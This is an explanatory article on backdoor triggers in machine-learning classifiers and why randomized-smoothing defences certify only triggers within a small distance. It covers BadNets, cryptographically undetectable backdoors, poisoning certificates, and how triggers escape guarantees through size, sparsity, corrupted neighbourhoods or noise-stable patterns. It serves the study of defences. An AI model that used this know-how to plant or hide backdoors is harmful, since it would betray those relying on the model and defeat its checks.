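# Backdoor triggers that smoothing defences cannot cover: distant triggers, triggers of meaning, and inputs without a usable distance

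## What is a backdoor trigger, and how does smoothing try to disarm it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The trigger is the pattern, change or condition in an input that sets off the behaviour. Suppose a company buys a program that labels photographs correctly in every test the company runs. But if someone pastes a small checkered patch, the trigger, into the corner of any photograph, the program labels it "stop sign". A photograph without the patch is a clean input, and the clean counterpart of a patched photograph is the same photograph before the patch was added.

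Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built something close to this for American traffic signs. Their triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and they trained one network per sticker to classify a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants, was 90 to 94 per cent across the three networks. On clean signs, a network without a backdoor averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy. The bomb network scored almost three points lower and the other two were within a point of it, so a buyer who checked accuracy on ordinary signs would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit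 sign with 95 per cent confidence.

A trigger can be much smaller than a sticker. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner made the networks give the attacker's label on at least 99.91 per cent of the triggered images. Gu and colleagues define the trigger as any property of the input that the attacker picks, which can include properties that nobody could paste on or peel off. *Capacity Overflow* (2026), for example, describes earlier backdoors that activate only after an image has gone through JPEG compression.

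### Two ways in

A backdoor can reach its victim by two routes, and what a defender can prove depends heavily on which one the attacker took.

In the supplied-model threat, an untrusted party trains the whole model and hands it over. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm controls every part of the training, including the random numbers, and delivers an accurate classifier with a backdoor. It then quietly sells loan approvals to applicants, who get them by changing a few of the least significant digits of the amount they request.

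In the second, the poisoned-data threat, the defender trains the model, but the attacker has altered some of the training examples. The attacker typically adds the trigger to a small fraction of the examples and, in the most common version, replaces their labels with the attacker's chosen label. A network trained on this data learns the ordinary task from the clean examples and the backdoor from the altered ones.

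Data poisoning is easy to confuse with the threat of a malicious model supplier, because the supplier may well poison the training data. Gu and colleagues did this, but their attacker supplied the model and could also change the learning rate or set the network's weights by hand. The two threats differ in who runs the training. A defender who runs it can change the procedure, for instance by adding noise to the training set, while one who receives a finished model can only choose how to use it.

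### Why disarm a backdoor without finding it?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that inspecting models for backdoors and discarding those that have one cannot work in general. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which most of cryptography rests), a supplier can plant a backdoor in any model, and no efficient test that only queries the model will reveal it. The trigger is a valid digital signature placed in part of the input, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under stronger cryptographic assumptions, they also proved that for some simple networks with one hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors in a class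 of deep networks can also be undetectable to someone with full access to the weights, but its backdoor makes distant inputs give nearly the same output and does not flip a label.

The backdoors attackers plant in practice may still be detectable, but an inspection that finds nothing proves little. A buyer would therefore like a way to use a suspect model so that any backdoor does no harm, along with a proof that it works. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), later attacks got round almost all of the defences supported only by experiments. Smoothing is the best-known candidate for a defence with a proof, and its proof is about distance.

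### How far apart are two pictures?

A distance, or metric, is a rule that gives a number for how different two inputs are. A computer stores a picture as a list of brightness values, so the rule can compare two pictures by comparing their lists. If a four-pixel picture changes from (10, 10, 10, 10) to (13, 10, 14, 10), the brightness differences are 3, 0, 4 and 0.

- The ℓ2 or Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences: √(9 + 16) = 5.
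- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference: 4.
- The Hamming distance is the number of places where the two lists differ: 2. It needs no arithmetic on the entries, so it works for words too. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" are at Hamming distance 1.

These rules disagree about which changes are small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it does in most of this literature, turning one black pixel white gives a Hamming distance of 1, the smallest possible for any change, and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. Brightening every pixel of a grey million-pixel picture by 1/255, which no eye would notice, gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.004, but a Hamming distance of a million and an ℓ2 distance of nearly 4. A guarantee about "small changes" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the distance.

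The ℓ2 distance matters most in what follows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate its size in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. On the usual brightness scale of 255 steps, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

### Smoothing, step by step

Researchers first developed smoothing to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make an honestly trained model get them wrong. Smoothing builds a new classifier around any existing one.

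1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh random noise to each. In the standard version every pixel value gets its own random number from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This σ is the noise level, and the defender sets it.
2. Run every noisy copy through the model and write down the label that comes out.
3. Return the label that came up most often. If its lead is too thin to rule out luck, return no label at all.

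Smoothing leaves the model and its backdoor unchanged. The defence uses the model's majority answer over many noisy copies of an input, rather than its answer to the input alone. The hope is that a trigger that works when it is pixel-perfect will fail to change the majority answer once noise has obscured it.

The drawback is that each prediction takes many queries instead of one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies, and the procedure gave no answer 12 per cent of the time. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer 1 per cent of the time.

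### The certificate

A hope is not a proof, and noisy averaging had been around for a while as a rule of thumb. Earlier authors had proved guarantees for it too, but looser ones. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much protection Gaussian noise gives. If the noisy copies of an input x produce a clear winner, then the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

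R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the noise level, pA is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the bell curve's area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. R is the certified radius, and the certificate is the proof that the label cannot change within that distance.

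Take σ = 0.5, with 99 per cent of the noisy copies voting for "cat" and 1 per cent for "stop sign". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, and

R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

No change to the picture within an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 can change the majority vote from "cat". If only 90 per cent had voted for "cat" and 10 per cent for "stop sign", the radius would have been about 0.64. More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes, but the votes rarely stay the same because the model makes more mistakes on very noisy pictures.

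The effect of a small change is limited because the noisy copies of the clean and altered photographs overlap. The copies of the clean photograph form a cloud of points, and those of the altered photograph form a second cloud of the same shape, a little to one side. If the shift is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost entirely, so a model that labels nearly all of the first cloud "cat" must also label most of the second cloud "cat".

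The formula comes from finding the worst model that fits the votes, meaning the one that labels the least of the second cloud "cat" while labelling at least 99 per cent of the first cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues show that this model divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length d, its share of "cat" votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. With the numbers above, the share drops from 99 per cent to 91 at a distance of 0.5, 63 at 1.0, 50 at 1.16, where "cat" loses its majority, and 25 at 1.5. Any other model that fits the votes keeps at least as large a share of "cat" votes at each distance.

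Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by an ℓ2 distance of roughly 190, yet it protects only against shifts of about 1. This is because the noise spreads over some 150,000 directions, while an alteration moves the image along one. Along any single direction the noise amounts to only about σ, so protection depends on how large the shift is relative to σ.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, which may be a deep network or a random function, trained well or badly. This generality was convenient for work on adversarial examples, but it is indispensable against a supplied model, which the attacker may have built in any way. The drawback is that the guaranteed radius, R, cannot be any larger without further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues show that for any shift longer than R, there is some model with exactly the same votes whose smoothed label changes.

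The defender receives a picture that may contain a backdoor trigger and has no clean version to compare it with. If the defender certifies the picture at radius 1.16, every picture within 1.16 of it gets the same label. Distance is the same in both directions, so if a trigger moved the picture by less than 1.16, the clean version is within that radius and the trigger cannot have changed the label.

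Even then, the certificate holds only with high probability, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network and the defender has to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Rosenfeld (2020) also stresses, in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, that the certificate guarantees a constant label but not a correct one. If a model mislabels the clean picture, the wrong label can still be certified. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures to reduce such mistakes, but the buyer of a supplied model has no assurance that the seller did the same.

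Rosenfeld extends the same mathematics to poisoned data by treating the entire process, including training, as one function of the training set and the test picture, and adding noise to the training set. Taken literally, this means training a new model for every noisy copy of the data, and a useful certificate requires thousands of models. Wang, Cao and colleagues were the first to try this on backdoors, in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They found that it works in theory, but that the smoothing methods then available gave limited protection in practice.

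In both versions, the proof covers only what lies within a radius. The single bright pixel on a dark corner is at an ℓ2 distance of about 1 from its clean counterpart, just inside the example's radius of 1.16. A white square of three by three pixels on the same corner is still very small, but it is at a distance of 3, well outside the radius.

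## What exactly does smoothing guarantee against a backdoor?

The guarantee depends on where the defender can add noise. Someone who buys a finished model can add noise only to its inputs, which limits how much the model's average output can change when someone alters an input. A defender who trains the model can also add noise to the training data, and the guarantee can then cover changes to that data too.

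### A model from an untrusted supplier

Cohen and colleagues' certificate holds for any model, including a malicious one, but it does not guarantee that the smoothed model is useful on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues address both robustness and usefulness in one theorem. Their models output a number between −1 and 1 instead of a label. For the bank's loan classifier, this could be a score where 1 means certain approval and −1 means certain refusal. Let h be the supplied model and f* the ground truth, which gives the correct score for every application. The smoothed model h̃ replaces h(x) with the average of h over noisy copies of x, at noise level σ.

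Besides the limited range of outputs, the theorem makes two assumptions:

- The ground truth is L-Lipschitz, which means that the correct scores of two inputs at an ℓ2 distance of r differ by at most L times r.
- The inputs follow a uniform distribution over some region U of d-dimensional space, and U has a finite, non-zero volume.

It then gives two bounds for any σ above zero. The robustness bound concerns any two inputs x and y:

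|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖.

The accuracy bound concerns average errors over U:

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84. Suppose an application gets a smoothed score of −0.8. A trigger has to add more than 0.8 to push the score above zero, and under the robustness bound this requires an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.21σ. At a distance of 0.52σ the bound reaches 2, the full width of the output range, so at that distance or beyond it no longer rules out any change in the score.

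The robustness bound needs no assumption about the model or the ground truth because, like Cohen and colleagues' certificate, it rests on the overlap of two noise distributions, one around x and one around y. The smoothed scores at x and y average the same scores of h and differ only in the weights, which come from these distributions. Since no score exceeds 1 in absolute value, the two averages cannot differ by more than the total change in the weights. The supplier cannot weaken this bound by choosing the scores, because that choice does not affect the noise.

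Calculating the overlap exactly gives a tighter bound than the theorem does. If r is the distance divided by σ, the smoothed scores differ by at most 2(2Φ(r/2) − 1), which never exceeds 0.8r. Goldwasser and colleagues' printed proof takes a different route and drops a cross term when expanding a square, but their bound still holds for the plain Gaussian average because 3.84 is larger than 0.8. With the exact overlap, the refused application is guaranteed to stay refused for changes up to 1.05σ instead of 0.21σ. If h only ever outputs 1 or −1, a smoothed score of −0.8 means that 90 per cent of the noisy copies were refused, and Cohen and colleagues' formula, which uses that percentage, gives 1.28σ. The theorem's constant is therefore a poor guide for setting σ in practice.

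### Why accuracy needs more

Averaging hurts accuracy when the correct answer changes quickly between nearby inputs, and no property of the noise can rule that out. The proof of the accuracy bound therefore splits the error of h̃ into two parts. The first is the error that h makes at the noisy points. The second is the gap between the correct score at those points and the correct score at x, which the Lipschitz condition limits. The noise moves an input by at most σ√d on average, so the correct score changes by at most Lσ√d on average. The bound contains 2Lσ√d because the proof also counts points that the noise moves from outside U into it.

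The assumption of uniform inputs limits the errors of h at the noisy points. Without it, a dishonest supplier could put a model's mistakes in regions where real inputs rarely fall. The mistakes would barely affect the model's measured error, but noise could move ordinary inputs into those regions. If every part of U is equally common, U contains no rare regions where mistakes could go unmeasured.

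The accuracy bound can fail near the edge of U. For simplicity, Goldwasser and colleagues set both h and f* to zero outside U, then apply the Lipschitz condition across the edge. This works only if the correct score fades to zero towards the edge. Suppose the correct score is 1 everywhere in U. Then L is 0 and the bound implies that smoothing a perfect model introduces no error, but an average taken near the edge includes zeros from outside U and so falls below 1. This matters for photographs because Gaussian noise pushes at least a few pixels of almost any photograph out of the brightness range.

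The edge disappears in a variant that Goldwasser and colleagues mention in a remark. In this variant, inputs are strings of d yes-or-no entries, all equally likely (the set of these strings is called the Boolean cube). Random flips of entries can then replace the Gaussian noise, and Hamming distance can replace ℓ2. Flipping entries always gives another such string, so the noise never leaves the region. Goldwasser and colleagues offer the Gaussian theorem only as an example of a wider family of theorems, which differ in their distance, noise and smoothness condition.

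The buyer can measure accuracy instead of trusting the accuracy bound. According to another remark, the robustness bound holds whatever the data look like, so the buyer can smooth first and then measure the accuracy of h̃ on held-out examples. Accuracy will be low if the ground truth is too jagged or the supplier has sold a model that performs badly under noise. This leaves the buyer much better off than before, because poor average accuracy is detectable, whereas a backdoor can escape every efficient test.

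As with the votes for a label, the buyer has to estimate h̃ from samples. With k noisy copies, the chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.01 is at most 2e^(−0.00005k). To be 99.9 per cent sure of being within 0.01 of the true average, the buyer needs about 152,000 copies, while being within 0.1 takes about 1,500. These numbers don't depend on how many entries the input has.

### Noise on the training data as well

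A certificate that covers only changes to the test input holds for any model, including one trained on poisoned data. But it guarantees only that a trigger it covers won't change that model's answer. If the poisoning also made the model's answer on the clean input wrong, the model will give the same wrong answer on the triggered input. A joint certificate, which covers changes to both the training data and the test input, guarantees that the answer matches what a model trained on clean data would have given on the clean input.

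In their 2020 attempt, Wang and colleagues treated the training pixels, the training labels and the pixels of the test picture as entries in one long list. They kept each entry with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise replaced it with a random different value. They did this 10,000 times, trained a two-layer neural network on each noisy training set and took a majority vote of the networks' predictions on noisy copies of the test picture. They measured distance as the number of entries changed across the whole list (the Hamming distance), so the attacker can change a limited number of entries anywhere in it.

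The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in pure black and white, with 100 training examples, which is about as easy as image recognition gets. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. At a radius of two entries, the model's certified accuracy was 36 per cent.

Protection against changes in two entries is not enough to cover even a single poisoned example with a one-pixel trigger, which normally changes three: the pixel in the training picture, the label of that picture and the pixel in the test picture. The noise corrupts roughly 7,900 of the list's 79,284 entries to guard against changes in just two. This imbalance largely explains the limited protection that Wang and colleagues reported.

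Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, set out to guarantee something different. Take a test picture that already carries the trigger. Their certificate guarantees that the picture gets the same label whether the training pictures contained the attacker's pattern or not, so the attacker gains nothing by having planted it. The guarantee holds if

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R,

where δᵢ is the pattern added to the i-th poisoned picture, r is the number of poisoned pictures and R is the certified radius. As in Wang and colleagues' method, it comes from a vote among models trained on noisy copies of the training set. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues found a fast way to compute the vote exactly. Neural networks still need all the separate training runs.

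The test picture is the same on both sides of this comparison, so the trigger in it can be any size. For the same reason, the guarantee does not ensure that the picture gets the same label with the trigger as without it. If a sticker hides most of a stop sign, a model trained on clean data may misclassify the sign, and the certificate then guarantees only that the poisoning does not change the wrong label. RAB also adds noise to the pictures but not to their labels, so the two training sets it compares must have the same labels. If the attacker has relabelled the poisoned examples, both sets contain the wrong labels.

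A more practical problem is that the sum under the square root grows with every poisoned picture. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. If an attacker moves 0.5 per cent of them, or 300 images, by an ℓ2 distance of 1 each, the combined distance is √300, or about 17. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, point out that noise strong enough to cover such distances would leave the model unable to predict anything. When they applied RAB's certificate to backdoors on MNIST's 1s and 7s, with changes of at most 1 to each picture, its certified accuracy became trivial once the attacker could poison more than 0.5 per cent of the training set.

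### Letting each model see only part of the data

Bagging avoids this problem by training each model on a small random sample of the data set, called a bag, which leaves out most of the poisoned examples. If 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned and each bag holds 100, then 37 per cent of the bags contain no poisoned example, another 37 per cent contain one, and fewer than 2 per cent contain more than three.

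BagFlip, a defence from 2022, combines bagging with random flips of pixel values and labels. Its guarantee covers a limited number of poisoned examples with a limited number of changed entries in each, so it suits small patches. A faint pattern over the whole picture changes every pixel, and according to Rose and Oprea, BagFlip can then certify no more than bagging does without noise. BagFlip also treats a label as another pixel, with the same possible values and flipping rate, so with black-and-white pixels it can cover relabelled examples only when there are two classes.

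Rose and Oprea's own framework separates what the attacker can do into four limits, which they call the threat vector:

- the number of training examples that the attacker alters;
- how far the attacker moves the features of each of them, for instance in ℓ2 distance;
- how far the attacker changes each of their labels, which usually just means whether relabelling is allowed;
- how far the trigger moves the test input.

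The attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete any. The earlier methods are special cases of Rose and Oprea's method or closely related to it. For example, BagFlip's certificates match theirs exactly in every setting that BagFlip handles.

To see how the limits combine, suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5 and the attacker can move each poisoned picture and the test picture by at most 1. If a bag contains s poisoned pictures, the bag and the test picture together move by at most √(s + 1), which is 2σ for a bag without poison, 2.8σ with one poisoned picture and 4σ with three. Without bagging, an attacker who poisons 1 per cent of MNIST alters 600 pictures, and the distance can reach 49σ. Rose and Oprea turn the distance for each s into an f-divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and average these, weighted by how often each s occurs. The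 result limits how far the vote can shift.

They trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. In the backdoor experiments, the attacker did not change the labels and could move the poisoned pictures and the test picture by at most 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On the 1s and 7s, certified accuracy was above 45 per cent with 2 per cent of the training set poisoned. This is far better than RAB, but a distance of 1 allows only one pixel to be fully changed, and the classifier only had to tell two digits apart.

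Limiting how far each picture can move also helps only when the limit is small. Rose and Oprea tested this on MNIST with an attacker who poisons the training pictures but leaves the test picture unchanged. A limit of 1 made the certificates substantially stronger. A limit of 2, which is reached by fully changing four pixels, gave almost the same certificates as no limit, so nearly all the protection came from bagging rather than from the noise. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks. On the 1s and 7s, strong noise on both pictures and labels gave certificates for up to 3.5 per cent poisoned examples, again with no trigger in the test picture.

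### Borrowing from differential privacy

A differentially private computation is randomised so that its result hardly depends on any one person's record. If training is differentially private, a few poisoned records can hardly change the model. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) use this to build joint certificates in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. They call a procedure (R, ρ)-robust at a given training set and test input if its prediction stays the same for every training set within distance R and every test input within distance ρ. In most of their experiments, R counts the training examples the attacker adds or removes, and ρ is an ℓ2 distance.

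Their main tool is the privacy profile. For each ε, it gives the smallest δ(ε) such that no outcome's probability can exceed e^ε times its probability on the altered data by more than δ(ε). If the winning label has a share p of the votes on the data in hand, its share on the altered data must be at least e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)), and the defender picks the ε that makes this bound highest. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The certificate holds if the winner's lowest possible share is above the runner-up's highest. Rose and Oprea use essentially the same quantity, which they call hockey-stick divergence, but they analyse noise added to the data. Saxena and colleagues can also use randomness inside the training algorithm, and they can work out a profile for each stage and combine them.

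In one of their combinations, the defender divides the training data among, say, 100 models, and each vote comes from a randomly chosen model classifying a noisy copy of the test picture. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and 99 per cent of the votes for "cat", the certified radius for the test picture is still 1.16 if nobody has tampered with the training data. Tampering reduces the radius because it uses up the same margin of votes as altering the test picture. To calculate the reduced radius, the defender assumes the worst about every model whose data the attacker may have reached and applies the usual Gaussian calculation to the rest. With 10 such models the radius falls to 1.07, with 40 to 0.58, and with 49 to zero.

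The other combination uses DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training. At each step it picks a small random batch of examples, caps each example's influence on the model and adds Gaussian noise to the update. Saxena and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, in batches of about 128 examples, for 8 passes through MNIST or 10 through CIFAR-10. They then added Gaussian noise to the test picture. Each additional pass weakens the certificates because it gives the poisoned examples another chance to influence the model.

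The joint results are curves of certified accuracy against R, for several sizes of change to the test picture. In one set of MNIST experiments, in which the attacker changed training pictures instead of adding or removing them, the change to the test picture was at most 0.2, a fifth of the distance produced by fully changing one pixel. Certifying DP-SGD also requires training many models and checking R + 1 separate cases, one for each mixture of added and removed examples. So far, the results show that one can compute such certificates for realistic training methods, but the certificates are still some way from covering the stickers and patches that attackers have used.

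### What the guarantees take as given

| Guarantee | Distance | What has to stay within a bound | What the prediction then agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | ℓ2, or Hamming for yes-or-no inputs | The trigger, relative to σ | The smoothed score of the clean counterpart, approximately |
| Wang and colleagues | Hamming | All changed pixels and labels, in training and test data together | The label from clean training data and a clean test input |
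| Weber and colleagues | ℓ2 | The combined change to the training pictures | The label that the same triggered input gets when the training pictures lack the pattern |
| BagFlip | Hamming | The number of poisoned examples, the changes to each and the trigger | The label from clean training data and a clean test input |
| Rose and Oprea | ℓ2 and related distances, or Hamming | Each of the four limits in the threat vector | The label from clean training data and a clean test input |
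| Saxena and colleagues | A count of examples for the training set, usually ℓ2 for the test input | R and ρ | The label from clean training data and a clean test input |

All six guarantees require the defender to choose a distance in advance and the attacker to stay within a bound on it. The defender cannot check the bound without the clean counterpart, the harmless input that the attacker altered to make the triggered one, and the defender never receives it. All the guarantees except RAB's also require this counterpart to exist. RAB's instead requires the poisoned training pictures to have harmless originals.

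Even when all of this holds, smoothing guarantees only that nearby inputs get consistent answers, not that the answers are correct. A model that refuses every loan is perfectly robust at every radius. Certified accuracy does count correct answers, but only on test examples with known labels, and the correct label for a new application is unknown. The accuracy bound of Goldwasser and colleagues is also an average. On a scale from −1 to 1, a single error can be as large as 2, so a smoothed model with an average error of 0.02 could still give one applicant in a hundred a score of −1 when the correct score is 1.

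## Why does the guarantee stop when the trigger lies far away?

An attacker can choose a trigger that moves the input beyond the certified radius. The white square of three by three pixels on a dark corner, from the earlier example, moves a picture by an ℓ2 distance of 3, which is 6σ when the noise has σ = 0.5. The cloud of noisy copies around the clean picture then barely overlaps the cloud around the triggered picture. Two Gaussian clouds whose centres are a distance r apart share 2Φ(−r/(2σ)) of their mass, which is 62 per cent at a distance of σ, 32 per cent at 2σ, 5 per cent at 4σ and 0.3 per cent at 6σ.

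The proof relies only on the shared part, and the supplier can choose any labels outside it. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies of the clean picture get the label "cat", the worst-case formula guarantees that at least about one in 8,000 noisy copies of the triggered picture gets it too when the trigger lies 6σ away, which is far too few to guarantee a majority vote for "cat".

Smoothing may still work beyond the radius, but there is no proof that it will. For example, a backdoor that checks for a digital signature in the last digits of an input will fail on noisy copies, because the noise scrambles those digits. The buyer, though, wanted a proof because they don't know what kind of backdoor the model contains, if any.

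Goldwasser and colleagues, who proposed smoothing in 2022 as a remedy for their own undetectable backdoors, say it is crucial to know in advance a bound on how far a triggered input can lie from the original. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add, or what type, can design a trigger that evades the defence, for instance by changing the trigger's magnitude or sparsity. They warn that, in the extreme, a backdoor may tolerate so much noise that adding enough to neutralise it makes the classifier useless even on clean inputs.

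A trigger can escape the guarantee by moving the input more than a few σ. Sparsity also matters, because each type of noise protects against changes that are small under its own distance. A faint pattern over the whole picture can defeat a defence that randomly replaces values, while a small bright patch works better against Gaussian noise.

The buyer's one advantage is being able to choose σ after the supplier has delivered the model. This advantage is small because too much noise ruins accuracy, and the supplier can estimate how much noise is too much.

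### How much noise would a small patch need?

A colour patch of three by three pixels covers 27 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If every value changes from one end of the range to the other, the patch moves the picture a distance of √27, or about 5.2.

The largest radius that a defender can certify depends on the number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, the best possible result is that all of them get the same label, but even then the defender cannot conclude that every noisy copy would. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share of noisy copies with that label is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.81, so the certified radius is 3.81σ. To cover the patch, σ has to be at least 5.2/3.81, or about 1.4.

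Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so noise at this level is wider than the whole range. On a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the noisy copy lies about 76 away from the original, while an all-black picture and an all-white one are only 55 apart. A model that gave every noisy copy of a picture the same label under this much noise would probably be giving every picture that label.

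Using more copies hardly helps, because ten million unanimous votes would reduce the necessary σ only to 1.08, and a billion only to 0.92. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, classifying a billion copies of one picture would take almost 13 days.

These figures assume the largest change a patch of this size can make. A black-and-white pattern on a mid-grey background changes each value by only 0.5, which halves the distance to 2.6 and the necessary σ to 0.68. That is still a lot of noise for a patch that covers less than 1 per cent of the picture. Larger patches need more noise, because the distance grows in proportion to the length of a side.

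### When the whole neighbourhood is wrong

A backdoor can also defeat smoothing without moving the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that smoothing assumes the model correctly labels most points in a small region around the input. That is reasonable for adversarial examples, where an honest trainer has made mistakes. But a malicious supplier can choose an input and corrupt the labels of the entire region around it, so that smoothing returns the wrong answer.

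In one hypothetical case, a tax authority buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The supplier keeps a secret list of favoured people whose filings the model always passes as honest. These people don't need to alter their forms, so there is no trigger to add and no distance between a triggered filing and a clean one. If the model also passes nearly all noisy copies of such a filing, the authority can obtain a certificate for the wrong answer, at the largest radius that the number of copies allows.

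Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that the attack causes no noticeable loss of accuracy over the population. This is plausible if the list is short. Suppose the model is 90 per cent accurate and the authority tests it on 10,000 filings with known answers. A supplier who corrupted the answers for one person in a thousand would lower the accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the variation of about 0.3 points expected from chance alone.

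For pictures, it is less obvious that the damage stays local, because the region involved is large. With σ = 0.25 and d = 3,072 brightness values, noisy copies typically lie σ√d ≈ 13.9 from the original picture, and this distance varies so little that about 99.9 per cent of them lie within 14.4. The attacker therefore needs control over points about 14 units away, even though the certificate covers changes of less than one unit.

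A ball of radius 14.4 contains less than a billionth of all possible pictures, wherever its centre lies. Corrupting it would barely affect the accuracy bound in the 2022 theorem, because that bound averages over evenly spread inputs. But photographs are not evenly spread. Two of them are 14.4 apart if their values differ by about a quarter of the brightness range (root mean square), and many unrelated photographs are closer than that. A supplier who mislabelled the whole ball would probably mislabel ordinary pictures too, and the buyer might notice.

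A different choice of region avoids this problem. Suppose the model shrinks each picture to an 8 by 8 grid by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so about 99.9 per cent of the noisy copies of the chosen picture end up within a distance of 1 of its shrunken version. The supplier corrupts only the inputs that fall within this distance. That is enough to change the smoothed model's answer, which requires only a majority of the noisy copies. An ordinary photograph falls within the region only if its shrunken version differs from the chosen one by less than about 18 of the 255 brightness steps, again as a root mean square, which makes it close to a duplicate at low resolution. Once the buyer smooths the model, the damage reaches only pictures within about 9 steps.

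So the objection also holds for pictures, although the attacker has to choose the region with some care. More noise makes the attack harder to hide, because the region has to grow in step with σ, but no amount of noise rules it out in principle. Smoothing is vulnerable because it queries the model only at points that the supplier could predict from the chosen input, so the remedy in the 2024 paper queries the model elsewhere. The attacker doesn't have to be the supplier, either. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues to note that poisoned data can defeat smoothing even when the training algorithm is honest.

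### Triggers that survive noise

Both problems matter more because a little noise does not easily disrupt real triggers. This may be surprising, since a triggered picture of a dog still looks like a dog and seems to sit among pictures with the label "dog". If the attacker's label occupied only a sliver of space there, a little noise should push the picture back out of it.

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the opposite. They took a picture, made 250 noisy copies of it and recorded the share p_k of the copies that got each label k. They then calculated the entropy of the labels,

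W = −Σ p_k log p_k,

which is zero if all the copies get the same label and largest if the labels are evenly spread. They did this for small corner patterns on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10. When a picture carried a pattern that the network had learned as a trigger, W was much lower than for clean pictures, particularly at low noise levels. Noise rarely changed the label. A pattern that the network had never seen in training had no such effect, so the mere presence of a patch does not explain the result.

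Triggers that worked better also had more stable labels under noise. Across 17 cases on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a trigger's success rate and the average W was −0.77. On Fashion-MNIST, where the attack shifted every class to a neighbouring one, it was −0.58 across 79 combinations of network and target class. Grosse and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's goal of making the picture's other features irrelevant once the trigger is present, since the noise mostly affects those features.

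A label that is stable under noise wins the smoothing vote by a wide margin, which gives it a large certified radius, so a defender could easily certify the attacker's label on a triggered picture. An ordinary poisoning attack can therefore corrupt the neighbourhood around every triggered input without anyone designing that region by hand.

The evidence is limited to images, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the main experiments reached only about 60 per cent accuracy on clean pictures because Grosse and colleagues deliberately stopped training early. The effect was clearest at small σ, so strong noise could still stop some of these triggers from working. Stability also does not prove that a network has a backdoor, since they used a known method for reconstructing triggers and found patterns that produced the same stability even in networks with no backdoor.

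### Can stability reveal the backdoor?

If a triggered picture keeps the trigger's label under noise, a large region around that picture must carry the label. If the trigger also moves the picture only a short distance, the region extends near the clean picture, where a defender can look for it. In *CBD* (2023), Xiang, Xiong and Li turned this idea into a backdoor detector with a guarantee. Their defender has the finished model and a small set of clean examples, but no triggered inputs and no access to the training data.

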